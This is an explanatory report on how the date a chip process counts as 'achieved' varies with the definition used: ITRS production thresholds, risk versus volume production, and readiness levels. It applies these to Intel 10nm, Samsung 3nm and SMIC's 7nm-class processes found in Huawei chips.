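# When a chip process counts as achieved: first shipment, economical volume production and China's gap in logic chips

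## Background: nodes, wafers and yield

A process node is a named generation of chip manufacturing technology, such as N7 from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Analysts usually estimate how far Chinese chipmaking trails the leaders by picking a level of technology and comparing the year each side achieved it. Much of their disagreement is about what counts as "achieved", even when they are looking at the same chip.

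Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, put its Kirin 9010 processor into a phone that went on sale in April 2024. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made the chip on a 7-nanometre-class process. The Tokyo teardown firm TechanaLye compared it with a processor that TSMC had made on a 5-nanometre process for a 2021 Huawei phone. The two chips were close in performance and in area (118.4 mm² for SMIC's and 107.8 mm² for TSMC's). Nikkei Asia's *China’s chip capabilities just three years behind TSMC, teardown shows* put SMIC about three years behind TSMC on that basis, but noted that a difference in yield remained.

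Other ways of counting give a larger gap. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* counts five years, from 2018, when TSMC began using its own 7nm-class process, to 2023, when SMIC's comparable process entered mass production. A stricter reader might say that SMIC achieves the node only when it can make such chips in quantity, at a yield and cost close to those of the leading foundries. If SMIC has not yet done that, the gap counted from 2018 had reached about eight years in 2026 and is still growing. When legislators asked Wu Cheng-wen, the head of Taiwan's National Science Council, about the three-year figure, Wu pointed to TSMC's advance towards 2nm and said the gap might exceed ten years.

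These figures can all be correct because they measure different things. Similarly, van Gerven's *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale* reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress in 2023 that the US had no evidence that China could make 7nm chips "at scale". A phone with a 7nm-class SMIC chip was already on sale, which showed that SMIC could make such a chip but not that it could do so at scale.

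### The three companies

TSMC is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. SMIC, founded in 2000, ranks third behind TSMC and Samsung, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce cited by LaPedus in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*. Much of SMIC's business is in older processes.

Huawei designs its chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and needs a foundry to make them. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until US export controls ended the relationship in late 2020, as Ahmad and Wagner (2026) recount in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a teardown report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei later turned to SMIC, whose most advanced work has become publicly known through Huawei's products.

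Because HiSilicon has designed chips for both foundries, analysts can compare a Kirin made by TSMC with one made by SMIC. But a finished chip's performance depends on its designers' skill as well as the quality of the process, and Nikkei Asia credited part of the Kirin 9010's performance to better design at HiSilicon. The three-year figure therefore partly reflects Huawei's skill in chip design.

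### What a node name measures

Through the 1970s and 1980s, node numbers matched two physical dimensions that were about equal. One was the gate length, the distance between the two terminals of a transistor. The other was the metal half-pitch, half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Each generation cut these dimensions by about 30 percent. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly one half, twice as many transistors then fitted on the same area of silicon. The sequence of 90, 65, 45 and 32 nm follows this rule, as the Intel engineer Bohr explains in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*.

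The link broke in the mid-1990s, when chipmakers began shrinking gates faster than everything else, so transistors at the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates. Later the gates nearly stopped shrinking while the node numbers kept falling. When Intel introduced its 22 nm generation in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long, the metal half-pitch was 40 nm and the fins (the upright slivers of silicon that carry the current) were 8 nm wide. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who leads an industry roadmap, told Moore in *The Node Is Nonsense* that by then the number had "absolutely no meaning".

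Node names are now loose labels that each company picks for itself. For example, Ahmad and Wagner describe SMIC's most recent process, N+3, as third-generation 7nm, while other accounts describe it as 5nm-class.

Comparing processes by a single physical dimension instead of the node label can also mislead. The finest wires on SMIC's N+3 repeat every 32.5 nm, while the equivalent wires on Intel's far more advanced 18A process, as shipped in its Panther Lake processors, repeat every 36 nm. SMIC is ahead by that measure. Yet N+3 packs 38 percent fewer transistors into a given area than 18A's densest cells, because wire spacing is only one of many features that determine how much room a circuit needs.

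For this reason, most comparisons between companies now use transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). Memory packs more tightly than logic, so density varies across a chip and analysts need an agreed sample. A common choice is a formula that Bohr proposed in 2017. It averages the densities of two standard building blocks, a small logic gate and a larger storage circuit, with weights of 60 and 40 percent to imitate the mix in a typical design.

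On this measure, Ahmad and Wagner found 113.4 MTr/mm² for SMIC's N+3 and 107.7 for TSMC's N6, a late member of TSMC's 7nm family. They put TSMC's N5 at about 138. N+3 is about 5 percent denser than N6 and nearly a fifth less dense than N5, which supports calling it a 7nm process rather than a 5nm one. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its Rubin AI chips, reaches roughly 224, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

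Density leaves out speed, power consumption and cost, and Intel's Michael Mayberry told Moore that no single number could capture how good a node is. Another limit matters more for deciding when a process was achieved. An engineer with an electron microscope can work out density from one working chip, but cannot tell from that chip how many others on the same wafer failed or what the wafer cost.

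### DUV, EUV and multi-patterning

Chipmakers build chips in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a mask that holds the pattern. The machine's optics shrink the image and focus it onto the wafer's light-sensitive surface, and the machine moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, as ASML's *Lithography principles* describes. ASML is the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines.

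The light sets a limit on how fine the pattern can be. ASML gives the relation, which physicists call the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ · λ / NA

Here CD is the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25.

Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines for fine layers use 193 nm light. The best of them hold a film of purified water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion, and reach an NA of 1.35. The formula then gives a floor of about 36 nm, and ASML's *Light and lasers* gives a practical figure of 38 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. Their NA is lower, at 0.55 in the newest models, but the wavelength is so much shorter that the floor drops to about 6 nm.

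Pitch is the distance at which a pattern of lines repeats, so lines 38 nm wide with 38 nm gaps have a pitch of 76 nm. That is about the tightest pitch that one DUV exposure can print. The finest wires on N+3 have less than half that pitch. SMIC achieves this by multi-patterning, which builds one fine layer out of several coarser steps.

The usual method is self-aligned double patterning. The chipmaker prints lines at a pitch the machine can handle, coats their sides with a thin film, and then removes the lines. The film from each line remains as two narrow walls, which doubles the number of features in the same space. These walls become the stencil for etching the layer below. In quadruple patterning, the chipmaker repeats the procedure with the walls as the new lines, which halves the pitch again.

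Ahmad and Wagner inferred from cross-sections of N+3 that SMIC used both double and quadruple patterning. The fins are about 32 nm apart, which fits a printed pitch of 128 nm divided by four. Two of the wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nm, fit double patterning. The lowest wiring layer, at 32.5 nm, is too fine for double patterning, which suggests quadruple patterning. In the TSMC N6 chip they examined for comparison, the lowest wires had a pitch of about 40 nm, which double patterning can produce. SMIC therefore needed more patterning work than TSMC to reach nearly the same density.

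Every added patterning step is another chance for a flaw, and the successive patterns must line up almost perfectly. The analyst Samirul Ariff Othman told Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, that the additional steps may lead to more alignment errors, more defects and lower yields than EUV. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, adds bigger dies and longer manufacturing times to these drawbacks.

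A 7nm-class process without EUV is not unique to China. TSMC introduced N7 without EUV in 2018 and adopted EUV only afterwards, with N7+ in 2019 and N5 in 2020. SMIC has taken the same approach at the 7nm level. Beyond that level, TSMC switched to EUV machines, which SMIC could not do.

SMIC could not use EUV machines because ASML is the only company that makes them for production, and export controls keep them out of China. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) described the restriction on EUV sales as already in place. That year the Dutch government also began to require licences for ASML's newer immersion DUV models. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) reported that the Dutch government had taken over from the United States the licensing of two older models. So SMIC's supply of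 foreign DUV machines is also partly subject to export controls.

Chinese replacements are at an early stage. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts China's production of DUV lithography machines at five a year, against ASML's 130, and reports that China's EUV prototype has not yet produced a chip.

### From wafer to working dies

When all the layers are complete, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into dies. A die is one chip's piece of silicon. People also use "chip" for the finished package, which in AI hardware often holds several dies, so a count of chips can differ from a count of dies.

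The number of dies on a wafer depends mainly on their size. A standard estimate, which appears in lecture slides at UMBC, a university in Maryland, is:

dies per wafer = πr²/A − πd/√(2A)

In this formula, r is the wafer's radius, d is its diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term, πr²/A, is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. It overcounts the dies because rectangular dies do not fit neatly against a round edge. The formula therefore subtracts πd/√(2A), the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, which is roughly the number of dies lost around the rim.

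The dies SMIC makes on 300 mm wafers, the usual wafer size for advanced chips, vary widely in area. The research firm TechInsights measured Huawei's Kirin 9000s phone processor at 107 mm². Ahmad and Wagner measured the later Kirin 9030 at about 140 mm². The computing die of the Ascend 910B, a Huawei AI chip, measures 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or about 665 mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*.

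| Die | Area (mm²) | Wafer area ÷ die area | Lost at the edge | Dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000s | 107 | 660.6 | 64.4 | 596 |
| Kirin 9030 | 140 | 504.9 | 56.3 | 449 |
| Ascend 910B computing die | 665 | 106.3 | 25.8 | 80 |

The AI die is about six times the size of the smallest phone die, but a wafer holds less than a seventh as many. This is because the wafer's round edge wastes about a tenth of its area with the small die and almost a quarter with the large one. These counts are estimates from a formula. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (De Vries, 2005) tested several such formulas against exact counts and found that the shape of the die matters as well as its area. Real wafers also lose some space to test structures and to the lanes where the saw cuts.

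Yield is the share of these dies that work, and it falls as die area grows, according to a University of Cambridge course page. The word can also describe the share that pass a later stage, such as the final test of packaged chips, but without a qualifier it normally refers to dies on the wafer.

A diagram in teaching slides from WPI, a university in Massachusetts, shows how die size affects yield on a wafer with small flaws scattered at random. If the wafer holds 13 large dies, 6 work, a yield of 46 percent. If it holds 68 small dies, 60 work, a yield of 88 percent. Each flaw ruins whichever die it lands on, so the number of ruined dies is nearly the same, at 7 and 8. But each ruined large die wastes more good silicon.

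A yield figure therefore means little without the die size. A foundry could report a high yield on phone processors and a low one on larger AI chips in the same month, from the same production line. To compare processes, engineers use defect density, the average number of flaws that ruin a chip per square centimetre of wafer.

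## What the industry means by "in production"

In the late 1990s, chip industry associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States began publishing the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a shared forecast of the technologies chipmakers would need over the next 15 years. Suppliers have to deliver early versions of new machines and materials two to three years before a chipmaker starts production. The forecasters therefore needed to fix what they meant by the year in which a technology arrives, and they defined three such years.

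### Demonstration, introduction and production

The glossary of ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) defines the year of demonstration as the year a leading chipmaker supplies a working sample to show that a design or process is feasible, typically at an event such as the International Solid State Circuits Conference. The chipmaker usually builds the sample with early development tools. The chip is often larger than the area a lithography machine can expose at once, so engineers stitch it together from several exposures, which is practical only for very small quantities.

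In the year of introduction, the chipmaker sends fewer than 1,000 engineering samples to key customers for early evaluation. It must make these samples with qualified production tools and processes.

Unless otherwise stated, the roadmap's dates refer to the year of production. In that year, a leading chipmaker begins shipping at least 10,000 units a month, using tools and processes that have passed customer qualification, and a second manufacturer follows within three months. In qualification, customers evaluate samples and approve the product for shipment, which can take one to twelve months. A factory that makes many custom chips may add their volumes together to reach 10,000.

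A chip's demonstration, introduction and production can be years apart, so the date it counts as achieved depends on the definition. The glossary's example is a one-gigabit memory chip that a manufacturer demonstrated in 1997. The roadmap put its introduction in 1999 and its production in 2003. The 2011 edition gives 2005 for production in the same example.

The definition of production became stricter over time. The roadmap's 2000 update, also titled *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, describes the 10,000-unit rule as carried over from earlier editions and adds the requirement for a second company. The 2003 edition made customer qualification explicit. That year, memory makers supplied new data based on production of customer-qualified chips, and several dates changed, including 250 nm from 1997 to 1998, 180 nm from 1999 to 2000, and 130 nm from 2001 to 2002. The earlier date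 for 130 nm had been a forecast, so ordinary delay may explain part of that change. The roadmap had treated the other two dates as history, but the stricter count still changed them.

### What the production date leaves out

The definition has no minimum yield, no maximum cost and no requirement that anyone make a profit. The number of wafers needed to reach 10,000 units shows how much this matters:

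wafers per month = good chips per month / (dies per wafer × yield)

A wafer holds roughly 449 dies the size of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor (140 mm²). Assuming 40 percent of them work, each wafer gives about 180 good chips, and making 10,000 chips a month takes only 56 wafers. The number of wafers needed stays small across a wide range of yields.

| Die area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Assumed yield | Wafers needed for 10,000 good chips |
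|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 449 | 70% | 32 |
| 140 | 449 | 40% | 56 |
| 140 | 449 | 10% | 223 |
| 665 | 80 | 40% | 313 |

The last row uses the area of the computing die in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. Even this case needs fewer than 11 wafers a day. A factory could throw away nine of every ten phone processors it makes and still meet the roadmap's quantity with 223 wafers a month. Factory size is usually measured in wafer starts per month, and 223 wafers is about 1 percent of the monthly capacity of a factory that can start 20,000.

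*The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011) allows for production to begin before yields are good. It sorts future requirements by how ready the industry is to meet them, and one category covers requirements that have only interim solutions. For these, chipmakers start production on time with workarounds and later close the remaining gaps in yield, process control and productivity.

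The committee used such a low threshold because it wanted to mark the start of a rapid increase. In the 2011 edition's model, a factory begins with 20 wafers a month and reaches its full capacity of 20,000 within nine to twelve months. The example assumes 140 mm² dies, 430 to a wafer, and a 70 percent yield, so output rises from about 6,000 chips a month to 6 million. Historically, a new leading-edge generation accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the industry's capacity within a year of first production.

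If output usually grows a thousandfold in a year, setting the threshold at 100,000 units instead of 10,000 would change the production date by only a few months. But the threshold matters a great deal for a company whose output grows slowly or stalls. Two factories could have the same production date even if one reached 20,000 wafers a month and the other never passed 200.

Elsewhere, the 2003 ITRS assumes that manufacturers must cut the cost of each transistor or bit of memory by 29 percent a year to stay competitive. The committee could leave cost out of the production definition partly because it had commercial companies in mind, which would not normally expand a process that lost money. That reasoning is weaker for a chipmaker that has state support or a customer that cannot buy from anyone else.

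### What the definition adds

The production definition also requires customer qualification, which a simple count of chips does not. A chip that works when an engineer tests it may fail after a year in a phone, and customers have usually checked for this before they approve a product for shipment. Qualification is therefore some evidence of reliability, though a customer with no other supplier may accept a worse chip.

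The other requirement is that a second manufacturer start production within three months of the first. If two companies start that close together, the necessary machines and materials are probably available to the whole industry. The requirement suits an industry-wide forecast, but it is less useful for judging a single company, because the company's date would depend on what a rival did. It doesn't help in judging SMIC's 7nm-class process, because TSMC had already been making 7nm chips for years when SMIC's appeared.

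### How later editions changed the definition

In 2009, the committee removed the units-per-month figure from its chart of a typical production ramp, because die sizes vary too much for one figure to fit every product. The glossary kept a figure but loosened it, and the threshold in the 2011 ITRS is 10,000 a month "or higher", depending on die and wafer size.

The rule about a second company also loosened, but only in the 2011 main text, which calls three months the ideal and allows a competitor to take longer, especially when companies choose different technical routes. The 2011 glossary still requires a second company within three months. Customer approval remained part of the definition.

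*The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2013) kept "Year of Production" as the heading of its main table. It also added the industry's node names, but only to show how they lined up with the roadmap's own measurements. The same table includes a planned move to larger, 450 mm wafers, with high-volume manufacturing beginning at 100,000 wafers a month, more than a thousand times the 56 wafers in the example above. The document therefore used very different thresholds for "production" and "high-volume manufacturing".

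The ITRS's successor, the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, sets requirements for logic and memory chips in "mainstream/high-volume manufacturing". This wording is closer to what many people have in mind when they ask whether China can make 7nm chips.

### Risk production and volume production

Foundries distinguish risk production from volume production. In risk production, a foundry makes chips to customers' designs on a process it has not yet fully proven, and the customers accept the risk of low yields or late changes to the process. Volume production comes later, when the foundry considers the process ready for regular large orders.

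The two stages can be a year or more apart. In *Technology Leadership*, part of its annual report for 2013, TSMC planned to start 10nm risk production in 2015 and volume production in 2016. It also reported that its 16nm process had completed manufacturing qualification "with good yield", which could mean a wide range of percentages.

The industry has not agreed on a quantity or yield at which risk production becomes volume production, so each foundry decides for itself. A foundry in risk production could easily ship 10,000 chips a month. At that rate, only the lack of customer qualification would keep it from meeting the first part of the roadmap's definition.

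### Low-rate and full-rate production

The US Defense Department separates small-scale from full-scale production more clearly. It rates products on a scale of ten manufacturing readiness levels, the top three of which concern production. *Manufacturing Readiness Levels*, by the electronics industry consortium iNEMI, uses nearly the same wording, so the scale is not limited to weapons.

At level 8, a manufacturer is ready to begin low-rate production. According to DoD's *MRL TRL Definitions*, it has proven its processes on a pilot line and checked its cost model against actual data. Its suppliers are in place, and no known problem poses a significant challenge to low-rate production.

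At level 9, the manufacturer has demonstrated low-rate production and can begin full-rate production. In a fuller description from TWI, a British engineering research organisation, the manufacturer must also meet its cost goals for low-rate production and control its processes to "three-sigma or some other appropriate quality level". Three-sigma control normally means that about 99.7 percent of measurements of a given feature fall within limits. It does not mean that 99.7 percent of chips work, since a chip has many features and one bad one can ruin it.

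Level 10 is full-rate production. AcqNotes' *Manufacturing Readiness Level*, a guide to US defence purchasing, explains that by then the product meets all its requirements for performance, quality and reliability, and the few remaining design changes mostly improve quality or cost. MITRE's *TMaF MRL with OE I Critical Activities* (2025) sums up the whole scale as a measure of whether a manufacturer can produce something "at relevant cost, scale, and schedule".

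This scale therefore includes cost and quality, unlike the ITRS definition. But the scale has no universal numbers either. The full rate for a fighter jet might be a few a month, so someone has to decide what rate and cost are relevant for each product. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended that the department strengthen its process-control criteria for starting production, and the department agreed.

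For a chip process, the scale would separate a foundry that can supply one phone model from one that can meet its customers' full demand. Both are "in production", but the first may still be at level 9.

### Intel's 10nm process

Intel's 10nm process shows that even a leading company can take a long time to get from first shipment to large quantities. It packs transistors about as tightly as TSMC's N7 and also relied on multi-patterning instead of EUV. The 2013 ITRS had placed the "10" node label in 2015.

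In January 2017, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, demonstrated a laptop with a 10nm processor at the CES trade show. Intel reported that it had shipped a small number of 10nm chips by the end of that year. In May 2018, a Lenovo laptop with a 10nm processor, the Core i3-8121U, went on sale in China. The processor was small, with two cores, and its built-in graphics did not work. Chipmakers often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest, so many observers took the missing graphics as a sign of low yield.

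Intel never published a yield figure for the process, but in April 2018 Krzanich told investors that yields were improving more slowly than expected and that volume production would move from the second half of 2018 to 2019. He attributed the difficulty largely to the number of patterning steps. Intel was about to start selling a 10nm chip before it expected to reach volume production.

Intel's first broad range of 10nm laptop processors, called Ice Lake, reached shops in the second half of 2019, but the economics took longer to improve. In March 2020 Intel's finance chief, George Davis, warned investors that 10nm would be less productive than its 14nm and 22nm processes had been. Intel did not report making more 10nm wafers than 14nm ones until July 2021, more than three years after the Lenovo laptop went on sale.

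### Samsung's 3nm process

Samsung described a test chip made on its 3nm process at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in February 2021. It announced on 30 June 2022 that it had begun "initial production", and held a ceremony for the first shipment in July. Samsung was the first company to announce 3nm production, and TSMC announced volume production on 29 December.

Outsiders took a year to find one of the chips, which TechInsights identified in July 2023 in a bitcoin-mining machine made by the Chinese company MicroBT. Mining chips are relatively easy to make on a new process because they are small and repeat one simple circuit many times. A mining machine contains a hundred or more of them, so 10,000 chips would fill at most about a hundred machines. Samsung could have met the roadmap's quantity in 2022 with one modest-sized customer.

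In late 2022, Korean media put the yield at about 20 percent. By July 2023, an analyst at the Korean brokerage Hi Investment & Securities estimated it at more than 60 percent. Samsung did not confirm either figure. If the 60 percent referred to small mining chips, the yield on a larger phone processor would probably have been much lower.

Later events fit that concern. Samsung's first 3nm chip for a consumer device, made on a second version of the process, appeared in a smartwatch in July 2024. Around that time, Korean media reported yields of about 20 percent for the Exynos 2500, a 3nm phone processor. Samsung used Qualcomm's processors throughout its main phone range in early 2025, and the Exynos 2500 first went on sale in a folding phone in July 2025.

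### The dates each definition gives

| Definition | Intel 10nm | Samsung 3nm |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration (ITRS) | January 2017 | February 2021 |
| Introduction (ITRS) | 2017 at the latest | June 2022 at the latest |
| First known product on sale | May 2018 | July 2023, when TechInsights found it |
| Production (ITRS) | 2018 or 2019 | Probably 2022 |
| Volume production | 2019 | Announced as "initial production" in June 2022 |
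| Full-rate production (level 10) | Between 2019 and 2021 | 2024 at the earliest |

Some of these dates are judgements. Neither company published its monthly output, so the ITRS production dates are inferred from the products and the small number of wafers needed. The full-rate dates are even less certain because they depend on how much output one expects from a company of that size. For Samsung, one could reasonably argue for 2025 or for no date at all.

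The rule about a second manufacturer is also hard to apply. TSMC announced 3nm production six months after Samsung, which is too late under the 2003 definition but acceptable under the main text of the 2011 edition. Both announcements came in 2022, so the year in which 3nm counts as in production would probably be the same under either version.

Intel's chip was on sale about a year before the company reached volume production, while Samsung announced production a year before anyone outside the company found its chip in a product. Judging progress by the first product on sale would therefore make Intel seem further ahead than it was, and could make Samsung seem further behind.

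Depending on the definition, the date for Intel's 10nm process moves by up to four and a half years, and the date for Samsung's 3nm process by at least three. Both companies are based outside China and had access to ASML's best machines. The roadmap's 10,000-unit rule is also at least as old as SMIC, which was founded in 2000. The industry describes new processes in general with this ambiguity about "achieved", which was not invented to make China look better or worse.

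SMIC's case is harder to judge, mainly because the company has published very little about its 7nm-class processes. Most outside estimates have to start from the chips in Huawei's products. Intel and Samsung, by contrast, told investors and the press when they thought production had begun, and Intel admitted that its yields were poor.

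## What a chip in a sold device proves

Outsiders usually date SMIC's advanced processes by a shipment criterion, under which a node counts as achieved once someone finds a chip made on it in a product on sale. A large part of the criterion's appeal is that anyone with a good laboratory can apply it without SMIC's cooperation.

The laboratory has to establish who made the chip, which process they used, and which foreign process it matches. A mistake on any of these points can lead to the wrong date for when SMIC achieved a process, and people have made all three mistakes about Chinese chips.

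### SMIC's record so far

The earliest known 7nm-class chip from SMIC is a bitcoin-mining processor for a company called MinerVa. TechInsights bought one on the open market and took it apart, as SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* reported in July 2022. MinerVa dated the start of production to July 2021 and described the product on its website that September. SMIC's financial reports still listed 14nm as its most advanced technology, and the company declined to comment on the teardown, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s top chip maker SMIC may have achieved tech breakthrough, experts say*.

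TechInsights then compared the chip with TSMC's 7nm process and found many similarities. It titled the announcement *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*. The title is overstated, since SMIC was using DUV lithography machines from ASML.

Sources differ on whether SMIC made the MinerVa chip on its N+1 or N+2 process. SemiAnalysis called the process N+2 in 2022, but Ahmad and Wagner, writing for the same firm in 2026, call it N+1. TechInsights also used "N+1" in the title of its comparison report. Later, in *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025), TechInsights described a phone chip from August 2023 as the first commercial N+2 chip it had found. N+1 therefore seems more likely.

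The phone chip was the Kirin 9000S, in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. It has more than five times the area of the MinerVa chip and has to run a whole phone instead of repeating one calculation. Huawei used N+2 again for the Kirin 9010 and 9020. In late 2025 it moved to N+3 with the Kirin 9030, in the Mate 80 series. TechInsights identified the process that December in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025).

| Chip | Product | SMIC process | On sale | Die area (mm²) |
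|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerVa | Bitcoin miner | Probably N+1 | By July 2022 | 19.3 |
| Kirin 9000S | Mate 60 Pro phone | N+2 | August 2023 | 107 |
| Kirin 9030 | Mate 80 series phones | N+3 | Late 2025 | 140 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | Mate XT 2 phone | N+3 and N+2, not confirmed by SMIC | September 2026 | 121 + 121 |

The date SMIC achieved 7nm depends on whether a mining chip counts. LaPedus and Tom's Hardware both start from 2023, which leaves out MinerVa's mining chip. If that chip counts and MinerVa's own account of when production began is accurate, the date is 2021.

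### What a sale establishes

A chip in a sold device is good evidence that the whole process works. For the Kirin 9000S, SMIC must have completed and aligned every layer, the finished chips must have passed their tests, and Huawei must have judged them reliable enough to sell under its own name. Huawei put the chip in an expensive phone, where widespread failures would have hurt the company badly, although it had little choice of supplier.

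Repeated use is stronger evidence than a first sale. Huawei launched several generations of phone processors made on SMIC's N+2 process, so SMIC could evidently keep using the process for a long time and for more than one design.

The date of a first sale is also only the latest possible date for when a process was achieved. SMIC had been making the MinerVa chip for about a year before outsiders identified it. If TechInsights had not bought a mining machine, people might still believe that SMIC reached 7nm in 2023.

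Finding a chip in a sold device does not establish the yield, cost or quantity of production. The MinerVa chip shows how small the quantity could be. By the usual formula, a 300 mm wafer holds about 3,510 dies of 19.3 mm². If 40 percent of them worked, SMIC could have made 10,000 good chips from eight wafers. MinerVa's machine holds three boards of 120 chips each, so 10,000 chips would have filled only 27 machines. SemiAnalysis described the process as being in mass production, but a teardown of one machine could not confirm that. Woz Ahmed, a consultant, told the South China Morning Post he doubted that yield and performance would be good so close to the limit of DUV.

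Later evidence can fill in some of this. In October 2026 Huawei announced that it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. That total helps in judging volume, but it doesn't change N+2's date of first shipment, which would still be August 2023 if Huawei had stopped after the first 10,000 phones.

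### Chips that were not what they seemed

Huawei's Qingyun L540 laptop, which appeared in late 2023, contained a 5nm-class processor called the Kirin 9006C. TechInsights opened the laptop and found that TSMC had made the chip, which some observers had taken as a sign that SMIC had developed a 5nm process. The package dated from around late August 2020, shortly before US sanctions ended TSMC's supply to Huawei, so Huawei had apparently kept the chip in stock for about three years.

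In this case the node label was correct, but the assumed manufacturer was wrong. Counting the chip as SMIC's would have credited SMIC with a 5nm process in 2023, when the most advanced SMIC process anyone had found in a product was N+2.

People made a different mistake about the Kirin X90. Huawei launched it in May 2025 in a folding laptop, the MateBook Fold, without giving details of the process. Reports from China described it as a 5nm chip from SMIC, and many people expected it to be the first product made on N+3. SMIC did make it, but TechInsights found that the chip was made on N+2.

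TechInsights also concluded that SMIC had probably not yet achieved a 5nm-equivalent process that it could run at scale. The chip alone is weak evidence for that. Designers choose a process long before a product goes on sale, so finding an older process in a new laptop doesn't show what else the factory can make. But other evidence supported the conclusion. LaPedus reported that Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told clients at about that time that SMIC's next process was still on a pilot line. A chip made with N+3 appeared in a phone about six months later.

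### TSMC dies in Huawei's AI chips

Huawei's Ascend AI chips are harder to attribute to one manufacturer because both SMIC and TSMC made dies for them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls, while SMIC was still building up its production. Huawei could use these dies in either the Ascend 910B or the 910C. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found logic dies from TSMC.

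That quantity is large compared with Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. A 910C holds two computing dies. If every other chip holds one, the 2025 shipments needed about 1.46 million dies, and the 2024 shipments needed between 0.5 and 0.76 million, depending on how many were 910Cs. The two years of shipments therefore needed at most about 2.2 million dies, not counting any lost in packaging.

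Patel and colleagues include SMIC's dies in the Ascend shipments from those years and expected some of TSMC's dies to last into 2026. But TSMC's dies could have covered all the shipments, so an Ascend chip from those years is not evidence of SMIC's abilities until someone has opened it and identified the dies.

The packaging date helped expose the Kirin 9006C, but it would not help much here. Huawei received these dies through intermediaries after its official relationship with TSMC had ended, and it could package them whenever it liked, so a recent date on an Ascend package is compatible with either manufacturer.

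The shipment date for SMIC's 7nm-class processes is based on the mining and phone chips, so the TSMC dies do not change it. But crediting SMIC with all of those dies would greatly overstate how many large working chips it had made, which could badly distort estimates of its yield and volume.

The problem may extend to newer processes. Patel and colleagues believe, but have not confirmed, that Huawei also had its Kunpeng 930 server processor made on TSMC's 5nm process. If they are right, a new Huawei chip could be 5nm without SMIC having had any part in making it.

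### Whether N+3 is a 5nm process

Before anyone had examined an N+3 chip, many people assumed N+3 would be SMIC's 5nm process. TechInsights wrote "5nm (N+3)" in its June 2025 report on the Kirin X90. After measuring the Kirin 9030 that December, it described N+3 as an extension of SMIC's 7nm-class technology, "significantly less scaled" than the commercial 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Its 2026 *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* repeated this finding.

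The 5nm label continued to appear in weaker forms. A week after its December finding, TechInsights described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology" in *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* summarized TechInsights' work with the words "not a 5nm-class node". Sankar had used "5.5nm" for the process SMIC was developing. Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7nm node but also describes Huawei as limited to "5–7 nm-class" processes.

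Comparing densities resolves much of this disagreement. N+3 is about a fifth of the way from TSMC's N6 to its N5 by Ahmad and Wagner's figures, so both "7nm" and "approaching 5nm" have some basis, though "7nm" is closer.

Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could reach 137.8 MTr/mm², about the same as N5, if SMIC managed several difficult changes at once. By that standard, SMIC would reach 5nm with its first N+4 product. Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, to use N+4, although a phone chip could use it earlier.

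### How the measurements fit together

Engineers build logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits arranged in rows of equal height. How much room the transistors take depends largely on the height of the cell and the gate pitch, which is the distance from one transistor gate to the next along the row.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
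| Cell height (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Pitch of the lowest wires (nm) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Density (MTr/mm²) | About 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Most of these figures come from Ahmad and Wagner's teardown. The gate pitch, wire pitch and density for N+2 are calculated from the percentage changes they report, and the density is only approximate.

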